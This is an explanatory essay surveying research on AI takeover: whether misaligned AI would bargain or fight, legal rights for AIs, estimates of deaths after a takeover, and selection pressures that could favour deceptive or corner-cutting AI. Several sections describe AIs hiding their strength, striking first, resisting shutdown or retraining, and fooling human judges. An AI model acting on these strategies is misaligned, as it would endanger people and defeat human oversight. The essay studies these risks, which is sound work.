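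For this reason, Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, thinks an AI with goals unlike ours would be more likely to negotiate than to fight. He argues that rational opponents go to war when they misjudge each other's strength, when they can't trust each other to keep a deal, or when they both want something that can't be divided. He sees no good reason to expect any of these between humans and AI. He doesn't think peace is guaranteed, and puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

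Barnett is probably right about division, because land and energy can be shared in any proportion. Misjudgement is more of a worry. An AI could prove its strength by demonstrating it, but that would warn people to act while they still could, so it might prefer to look weak. Trust is the hardest of the three problems, because the balance of power would keep changing.

Suppose that five years later the machines are almost certain to win a war, and each side would lose only one unit from the fighting itself.

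| | Today | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' chance of winning | 60% | 98% |
| What machines expect from war | 50 | 97 |
| What humans expect from war | 30 | 1 |
| Most that machines would leave to humans | 50 | 3 |

The two sides could agree today that humans will keep 40 units for good. But in five years the machines would have no reason to leave humans more than three, and no court or army could force them to keep the agreement. Humans who foresaw this might decide to fight now, while they could still expect 30. That would give the machines a reason to strike first or to hide how fast they were growing. War becomes likely even though both sides know of a deal they would prefer to war.

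Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. They mention one way to ensure the machines would still have a lot to lose, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources the machines valued if they took over. It would work only until the machines learned to disable it, and it could go off by accident.

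Even a lasting deal might be a bad one for humans. Machines would never concede more than they would lose by fighting, and people need a lot of resources, with farming alone taking up about a third of the world's land. If machines could remove humanity with little loss to themselves, the deal might support only a small part of the present population.

### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think the law could make it easier to keep peace between humans and AIs. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and a company that found its AI pursuing the wrong goals would switch it off or retrain it. An AI that could resist would have reason to, and the police and the army would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein use illustrative numbers to model this as a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or attacks by trying to disable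 it permanently.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding off. If humans hold off, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding off too. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

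A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Giving AIs a right not to be switched off wouldn't solve it either. Humans would give something up and get nothing back, so an AI would expect them to withdraw the right when it became inconvenient.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for time on somebody's computers, and a court could enforce a deal that small. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than the 5,000 it would have got from a successful attack, with more deals to come.

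There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of trade between countries have similar findings. But all these traders were human, and none could do everything the others did at a fraction of the cost, so the evidence is about cases where *h* and *m* are fairly close.

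In the model, contracts make peace worth more than 5,000 to each side, but an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible but not certain, and the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discounting is very mild. If each deal counts for more than 0.06% less than the one before, all future deals together are worth less than 5,000, and no number of them is enough. This limit allows the value of trade to shrink by about 20% a year if there is a deal every day, but by only 0.06% a year if there is one deal a year. An AI that expected human work to be worthless in a decade would discount future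 trade heavily.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge most of these limits. They propose their scheme for AIs of "moderate power", which could do humans great harm but might lose an all-out fight. They accept that if human labour lost all its value, the AIs would again prefer seizure to trade, though they think comparative advantage could delay this for a long time. They also oppose giving AIs a right to copy themselves, because a huge population of cooperating copies might no longer have any reason to keep the peace. A successor population would be of this kind, so their scheme is better suited to the years before one exists.

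### The stationary bandit

The economist Henry Thompson argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even machines that had already won and could take whatever they liked might still hold back. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, but a stationary bandit, who will rob the same villages next year, does better to tax the villagers and leave them enough to plant another crop. Butler's machines, which looked after people as a farmer looks after livestock, reasoned in much the same way.

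Thompson considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people mine. He takes away humanity's protections one at a time:

- If governments can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI buys its zinc.
- If no government can punish the AI but people can flee to a rival AI, it takes only a little, so that they stay.
- If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI taxes them so that they have a reason to keep mining.
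- If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can refuse to mine more than they need themselves. There is then little to steal, and a fairly patient AI pays in advance.

Humans do worse at each step, but Thompson concludes that total plunder would happen only if humans could neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI was also impatient. He thinks an AI would probably be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more destructive.

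The argument about patience depends on what the AI can do with the resources after seizing them. Suppose taxing people brings in 4 units a year forever, while seizing everything brings in 10 at once and a smaller amount each year afterwards. An impatient AI gives each year half as much weight as the year before, and a patient AI gives it nine-tenths as much.

| Yearly income after seizure | AI | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | Better choice |
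|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ruined humans produce little) | Impatient | 8 | 11 | Seize |
| 1 (ruined humans produce little) | Patient | 40 | 19 | Tax |
| 5 (machines work the mines) | Impatient | 8 | 15 | Seize |
| 5 (machines work the mines) | Patient | 40 | 55 | Seize |

Thompson assumes that income after seizure is always lower than income from taxes, as in the first two rows. Patience then protects people, because a patient AI cares about the future taxes it would lose. But if machines can run the mines better than people can, as in the last two rows, a patient AI has even more to gain from taking over. The threat to stop mining fails for a similar reason. Although an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug up, it can take the mine and dig the zinc itself.

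Thompson justifies his assumption in a footnote with comparative advantage. The AI's thinking time might be so valuable for other work that it would rather leave the mining to humans. But the earlier problem remains, because the humans occupy land and use energy that the AI could give to simpler machines.

He briefly considers the separate case of a self-sufficient AI, which he says would have little reason to steal. Its industry might harm people as a side effect, he writes, but they could then pay it to be more careful, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were worse. But willingness to pay isn't enough, because the AI might still want people's land and energy and could take both.

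Where the bandit argument holds, people survive as taxpayers or property. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but says a patient owner would still provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised output. This protection applies to each person separately, so a ruler who keeps people only for what they produce has no reason to keep anyone who produces less than they cost to support.

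## Would AIs in control let humans live because it costs them so little?

An AI with the whole Solar System at its disposal could keep humans alive with a tiny fraction of its resources, but an AI that was indifferent to them would have no reason to use even that. Whether AIs in control would let humans live therefore depends largely on whether they would care slightly about people, and whether slight concern would be enough. Researchers who have estimated the death toll of an AI takeover expect anywhere from about half of humanity to nearly everyone to die.

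### What Earth's sunlight is worth

Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered them with a calculation. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors but leaves a gap so that light still reaches Earth. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc of area π*r*². In metres, its share is

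$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{r}{2d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{6.4\times10^{6}}{3.0\times10^{11}}\right)^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{-10}$$

The gap would deprive the AI of about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Even if he handed out $77 at random, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on. Whether he spends the money depends on whether he wants what it buys, and very little on the size of his fortune.

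An AI that wanted people to live would need little of the Solar System's energy to support them. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies use 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes at least a hundred times as much, because crops store so little of the light that falls on them, but even that is a small part of the sunlight Earth receives.

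Yudkowsky's calculation refutes the argument he was answering, but it doesn't show whether an AI would want people to live, which he treats as a separate question.

### How little concern might be enough

Soares made a similar case in 2023 in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, replied in the comments. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between one billionth and one trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, nearly all of it by avoiding delay. He guessed that keeping Earth liveable while it built up its industry might delay an AI by about a month, and probably by less than a year. Distant galaxies take billions of years to move out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI delayed by a month would lose very roughly one part in a hundred billion of the resources it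 could have reached.

If that is right, even very slight concern for people could outweigh the gain from killing them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano pointed out that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they don't believe in.

However, these fractions are tiny only because the AI expects to own galaxies. A machine economy that hasn't yet left Earth has few other resources, so leaving farmland alone and keeping the planet cool could mean giving up much of its growth. A patient AI might accept this as a brief delay, but an AI that cared mostly about the next ten years would not.

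Another gap in the argument, raised in a discussion of later work on the same question, is that caring slightly about something doesn't always mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't fill 1% of the fruit bowl with apples. Humans could even be less safe with an AI that can reach more of the universe. Suppose an AI thinks humanity is worth a thousandth of a galaxy, and that sparing Earth takes a billionth of everything it can reach. If it can reach a thousand galaxies, sparing Earth takes a millionth of a galaxy, so it lets people live. If it can reach a billion, sparing Earth takes a whole galaxy, which is more than it thinks humanity is worth.

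Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control misaligned AI, replied that he had in mind a different kind of concern, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources however rich it became. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even people who try to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. That is true of most people, but the example depends on their objection to killing, which an AI might not share.

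### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano expects AI systems to have many different values rather than a single goal, and the more values an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one of them involves concern for people. Humans are his main evidence. Evolution did not specifically select them for kindness to creatures too weak to matter, yet he thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on such creatures. Training might also make AI systems kind, since they learn to imitate people who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating users well. Humans are the only example we have of minds this capable, so he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that AI systems would lack this kindness. He could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance that they have it to 50%, but not to 10%.

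An AI might also spare people because of other powerful agents. It might one day meet aliens who would pay it for having kept humans alive, or suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated a defeated species. Some researchers add *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate do each other a favour because each predicts that the other will do the same. Soares said that one version of this idea looked like "mumbo-jumbo" to him, and that people appeal to helpful aliens once they have given up on solving the real problem. He accepted that an AI might store records of human brains to sell to aliens, though most people would consider that death.

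Soares's main reply is that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes far more capable and reflects on what it wants, is almost as hard as the whole *alignment* problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended. An AI might well pick up some value connected with people, but once it could rebuild the world, living people might not be the best way to satisfy it. For instance, an AI that had learned to enjoy human approval might prefer to make simple puppets that approved of everything it did. On this view, an AI with partly human values would be more like someone who cares a great deal about a slightly different thing than like someone who cares a little about people.

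Christiano thinks Soares makes kindness sound more delicate than it is. A helper who sees that people hate the help will usually try something else, and doesn't need a complete theory of what is good for people to avoid killing them. But he accepted that evolution had little time to work on humans after they became intelligent, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they grow more capable. If kindness kept reducing an AI's reward during that training, it would eventually disappear.

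Christiano has the better argument about how confident to be. One example of a kind species is weak evidence, but it makes near certainty that AI systems will lack kindness hard to justify. It isn't enough to show that they will probably be kind.

### Kept alive, but altered

In a later exchange with Christiano, Soares said he had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He and Yudkowsky develop this worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who love nature might still, if they could, get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might want to edit them, because its wish to preserve them would mix with everything else it wanted.

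An AI could also interpret "letting people have what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish, including somebody's eventual wish for humanity to end. It might hold people forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. It might give all animals nearly the same weight as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, because they don't expect an AI to care even this much.

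Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would take more of an AI's resources than moving people into a shelter while the AI's industry boiled the oceans, and that the shelter would take more than scanning people's brains and running them as software. The software might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. The less an AI cared about people, the more reason it would have to choose the option that satisfied that concern with the fewest resources.

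This objection is a good reply to anyone who assumes that slight concern for people would give them a good life. It is a weaker argument that people would die, since they survive in most of these examples.

### How many would die after a takeover?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive at the time and carry a 25% chance of human extinction. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs gaining effectively all power, other than through deals with humans that they go on to honour. He counts drastically altering people without their consent as killing them, so his figures already include some of the outcomes that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

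He considers three ways in which people might die in large numbers.

| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industry makes Earth unliveable as a side effect | 25% | 15% |
| The AIs kill to win power or keep it | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| The AIs want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |

The figures for killing to win or keep power assume that industry hasn't already caused extinction. The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% and brings the expected share of people who die to roughly half.

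The figure for industry depends on slight concern. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a little, whether from their own values or because somebody else would reward them for it. He then allows for three situations in which a little wouldn't be enough:

- The AIs are impatient, so that even a month's delay seems expensive.
- Several AIs are racing to build up their industries and can't agree to slow down, so any that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
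- The AIs never get round to it. Human organisations are bad at cheap, minor tasks that have nothing to do with their main work, and AIs might be too.

He puts the combined chance of these at about 20%, or 15% once he allows for AIs that care a lot. Concern would then save most people from the effects of industry in about 72% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.85), leaving 28% in which it would not. He lowers this 28% to 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

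The result depends heavily on the first number, the chance of slight concern. One reader of the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. With 15% in place of 85%, the same calculation gives 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%, and the chance that industry kills a large share of people rises from 28% to 87%. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. His numbers are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

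If many AIs replaced humanity, competition among them might matter more than the average AI's values. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. A few days' head start would gain almost nothing for machines as a whole, but it could decide which of them wins a war. Even if each machine cared slightly about people, they might still kill them if none could safely be the first to hold back. Weaker AIs might also kill more people during the takeover than stronger ones would, because they would find it harder to make humans harmless without killing them.

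John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks the death toll would probably be either very low or nearly total. He doubts that billions would die passively as the oceans boiled. He expects them to fight, and either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He argues that societies hold up under attack until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail, after which deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would be coolly rational, because today's systems often seem to have slipped into a deluded or malicious persona when they defy people.

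| Levin's outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a few people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

These chances cover every outcome, including those without a takeover. Levin says they imply about 89% expected fatalities if there is a takeover. That figure follows if every takeover falls in the first two rows and about half of humanity dies in the second: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%. But those assumptions give no chance to a takeover in which nearly everybody lives, which Christiano and Greenblatt think slight concern for humans could produce. The gap between 50% and 89% therefore comes partly from which kinds of takeover each man considers likely.

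Levin's point about resistance is a good objection to any scenario in which people just wait to die, but less so if the AI has already disarmed them. The comparison with airliners is weaker, because disasters that strike whole populations often kill an intermediate share, as the Black Death did when it killed between a third and half of Europe's population.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks developers should aim for much more than slight concern. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AIs would soon seek survival and control, and that people shouldn't try to dominate them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He wanted companies to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby (Rogelberg,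 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expected that most of these AIs wouldn't want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die.

According to Entrepreneur, Hinton didn't know how to build one. Three months later, an interviewer asked whether anybody had started working on it, and he answered "Not really".

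Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also spoke at the conference, responded to his idea by saying that humans must stay in control from the start, according to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025). LeCun was more sympathetic. The Decoder reports that he called it a simplified version of his own plan, in which engineers build in fixed goals and guardrails. These would include empathy, obedience to humans, and simple rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. A columnist at TechCentral.ie called the proposal sexist, though perhaps not in intent.

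Li's objection is the most serious of these. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". But a baby controls its mother only in that she responds when it cries. She decides where it lives, what it eats and whom it meets, and the baby, unlike humanity under such an AI, will one day grow up. If Hinton's plan worked, people would be safe and well looked after but sidelined.

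The plan also has to overcome Soares's objection, since strong concern of the right kind is at least as hard to instil as slight concern. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) makes a first attempt in a very small simulated world. A neural network earns reward for its own task, but occasionally someone asks it for water and will come to harm unless it helps within two steps. Sometimes the water is poisoned. The network can then serve the poisoned water, continue its own task until it is too late to help safely, or swap the water and serve it clean on the next step.

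A "mother" network trains the "child" network to score each action by the worst harm it could make unavoidable. After the mother is removed, a veto blocks any low-scoring action whenever a better one is available. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials, including trials with people they had never encountered.

In Balogh's mathematics, the veto holds no matter how much reward the network could gain by ignoring people. If care only scales the reward down, a large enough reward outweighs it. A fixed penalty for harm works only if the network's possible gain is limited and the penalty is large enough. An AI with slight concern for people has a small penalty, which might not stop it from harming them if it could gain whole galaxies.

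The experiment is much simpler than the case of a superintelligence. Balogh defined harm in advance, described the world with only 27 kinds of situation, and gave the network no way to tamper with the veto. He has no general result on whether a network that could remove its care would keep it, which is the most important part of Hinton's argument.

### Overall probabilities

Greenblatt's figures apply only if AIs have already taken over. Other researchers have estimated the overall chance of disaster. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports two such estimates from September 2026, made after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, thinks the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years is greater than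 one in ten. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, put the chance of humans losing control at "way above 50%".

The table sets these beside two older sets of estimates, from Hinton in June 2025 and from Christiano.

| Researcher | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Tegmark | Humans lose control of AI, if an unrestricted race to build "billions of superintelligent robots" continues | Next few decades | Well over 50% |
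| Hinton | AI displaces and wipes out humans | Not stated | 10–20% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | No limit | 22% |
| Christiano | Most humans die because of an AI takeover | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 11% |

Tegmark and Hubinger are estimating different things, so Tegmark's higher figure doesn't make him five times as worried. Hubinger's estimate is for everyone's death, while people could survive the event Tegmark describes. Tegmark also allows more time, and his figure assumes a race that governments might stop, so unlike Hubinger's it isn't an overall probability. Someone who put the chance of losing control at 60% and accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would put the chance of extinction at 15%. That person could agree with both Tegmark and Hubinger except on the dates, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover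 causes within 300 years, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten.

The dates are also in dispute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects reaching that level to take years, if not decades. Someone could agree with Hubinger about what a superintelligence would do and still reject his figure because they don't expect one within ten years.

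## Could humans be pushed aside without any machine intending it?

Humans could in principle be pushed aside even if every machine did what its owner asked. Companies, armies and governments might each hand more of their work to AI because their rivals were doing so, until people had little influence left. People would probably survive this at first, but they could die later if machine-run companies outbid them for land, food and energy and no government intervened. Researchers disagree about whether people will keep control over which AIs spread, and about how well votes and property would protect people whose work nobody needed.

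### Selection without a plan

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will shape AI systems as it shapes living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions DNA, and Hendrycks thinks AI will meet them all:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ. Companies adapt AI systems to different jobs and give them different goals and limits.
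2. **Retention.** New versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing systems and reuse their designs and training data.
3. **Differential fitness.** Some kinds spread faster than others. Customers drop a weak product, and rivals imitate a strong one.

Under these conditions, traits that help an AI spread become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. Hendrycks expects many of these traits to be bad for people. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law for profit when it expects to go undetected. An AI that is hard to switch off, perhaps because a power grid relies on it, will stay in use longer than one that is easy to replace. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is. Companies and armies that refuse to use such systems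 fall behind those that use them.

Hendrycks calls these traits "selfish", meaning only that they help an AI spread at the expense of others. He compares this with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals. Killing the cubs makes their mothers ready to mate sooner, so the habit spreads even if no lion understands why.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Businesses use 1,000 AI agents, of which 900 are careful and 100 cut corners when they can get away with it. Cutting corners earns a little more, so in each round businesses increase the number of careful agents by 20% and corner-cutters by 50%.

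| Round | Careful agents | Corner-cutting agents | Corner-cutters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 2,239 | 759 | 25% |
| 10 | 5,573 | 5,767 | 51% |

After another ten rounds, 91% of the agents would be corner-cutters, even though nobody chose that outcome and no agent was trying to multiply.

If people could spot the corner-cutters and scrapped a fifth of them after each round, the corner-cutters would grow by 20% per round (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), the same rate as the others, and would stay at 10% of the total. If people scrapped 30%, their share would fall to about 3% by the tenth round.

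### Who does the breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but many breeds became gentle and obedient because people bred the animals with those traits and killed the ones that attacked people. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard AI is domesticated, because developers decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

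Boudry and Friederich also point out that engineers redesign AI in large, deliberate steps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas wild animals mostly change through small, random mutations. They don't claim that domesticated AI must be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill.

Two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they doubt that breeders can stay in charge. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objections:

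- Anyone can copy and modify an AI model that its developer has made freely available, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.
- A developer may select for docility, but a website may then select for holding people's attention, and a criminal for getting past filters.
- Markets can reward the company that releases first over the company that is most careful.
- Farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't make cows harder to control. Developers breed AI for intelligence, which might.

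Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced new crops without a central plan, and because they wanted different things, the crops developed in different directions. If criminals breed an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminals. Chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. When developers catch a model deceiving people, they retrain it, so deception makes a model less likely to spread.

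Boudry is right that this isn't blind evolution. But many deliberate choices could still add up to sidelining people, even if nobody chose that result. A company that would prefer careful agents, but would go bankrupt if it used them, has little control over which kind spreads. His point about retraining also applies only to deception that developers notice.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines unnoticed deception. In its model, AIs design their own successors, and an AI's fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Fitness doesn't have to rise, because people can choose only among the successors the AIs design, and these might get steadily worse. But if fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself, the population ends up at the highest fitness it can reach.

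Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is its real ability plus its success at fooling human judges. Say one AI scores 9 for ability and 0 for deception, while another scores 8 for ability and 3 for deception. The judges see 9 and 11, so they give the second AI more computing power. In the long run, selection favours AIs that are both capable and deceptive. In this simple model, AIs don't communicate or adjust to how people behave. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement.

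Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that objective tests have a weakness of their own. They ran markets of 20 AI agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with slightly different written instructions. Over 25 rounds, the agents answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, they paid no fine for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

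When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. They picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the language model rewrite that agent's instructions for the newcomer. For comparison, they ran a version without money, replacing two agents at random each round.

| Market | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Tokens per answer in first round | Tokens per answer in last round |
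|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No money, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the token market, the agents that used the fewest tokens were also the least accurate, because agents need tokens to work through a sum. The market didn't reward wrong answers directly. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have been scheming. In eight of this market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder.

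Bad arithmetic is different from selfishness, and real customers would soon stop paying for wrong answers, but the experiment does show that an objective test protects only what it measures. If careful behaviour takes time or money and nobody measures it, competition could remove it in the same way.

Müller and his two co-authors warn in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by how it behaves, and that their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, reports that the three want the reproduction of AI to stay under "absolute and complete" central human control. That would be hard to achieve because anyone can download and copy some models.

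Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral one day, through an accident or somebody's malice. Trying to stamp it out would favour the copies that were best at evading people, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He still expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That comparison is reassuring while AI needs people to run its power stations, but self-sufficient machines wouldn't be parasites, because they could survive without their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that humans exterminated several large animals, but thinks feral AIs would also have to compete with tame ones.

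### When nobody needs people's work

People could lose influence even if every AI were obedient. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that owners already protect AI from interference, improve it, and get it more chips and energy, all things Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI to do for itself. In his view, today's language models have no lasting final goal of their own and work on whatever goals their users give them. He is also unsure that the kind of selection Hendrycks describes can shape AI systems much, since they lack the large, varied populations and life cycles of living things. He still expects control to pass gradually to AI as owners let it make more of the important decisions.

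Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why this could be dangerous. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because none of them could function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

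About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines did the work, much less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to cater to them.

This could happen without any company wanting it. A firm that had people check every decision would be slower than rivals that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs that machines seemed likely to take, and employers would then need the machines sooner. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so good wages during the transition would be weak evidence that people were safe.

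Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive. Even dictatorships had reason to educate their workers, and South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after they began educating theirs. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, with machines as its police and soldiers, would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens.

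**Culture.** Ideas have always spread through people, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI wrote, recommended and passed on most of what people read, a harmful belief might keep spreading even if it ruined its followers. Human culture could still flourish on the margins. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for making and sharing art but little influence over the countries around them.

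Their example of a machine-friendly idea is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later get other companies' models to adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence that ideas can spread without people, since it spread largely because users and journalists found it fascinating. The case for culture is more speculative than the other two.

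Changes in one area could weaken people's defences in the others. A company that had replaced its workers would have more money to lobby for laws that made replacement cheaper, and to pay for media that persuaded voters to accept those laws. Voters who depended on AI for news and advice might find it harder to oppose such laws together, so the next company would face fewer obstacles. Governments might then fail to correct the economy, because the economy would be changing them too.

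Few replies to this argument have been published so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential jobs still needed people, those workers could halt the economy by striking. But only those few workers would have this power.

### The comparison with oil states

Binder expects automation to weaken the tie between governments and citizens, and writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Rulers in existing petrostates can ignore their people because their revenue comes from oil instead of taxes, and he notes that they often do.

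Research on oil states partly supports him. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exports of other commodities did not. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

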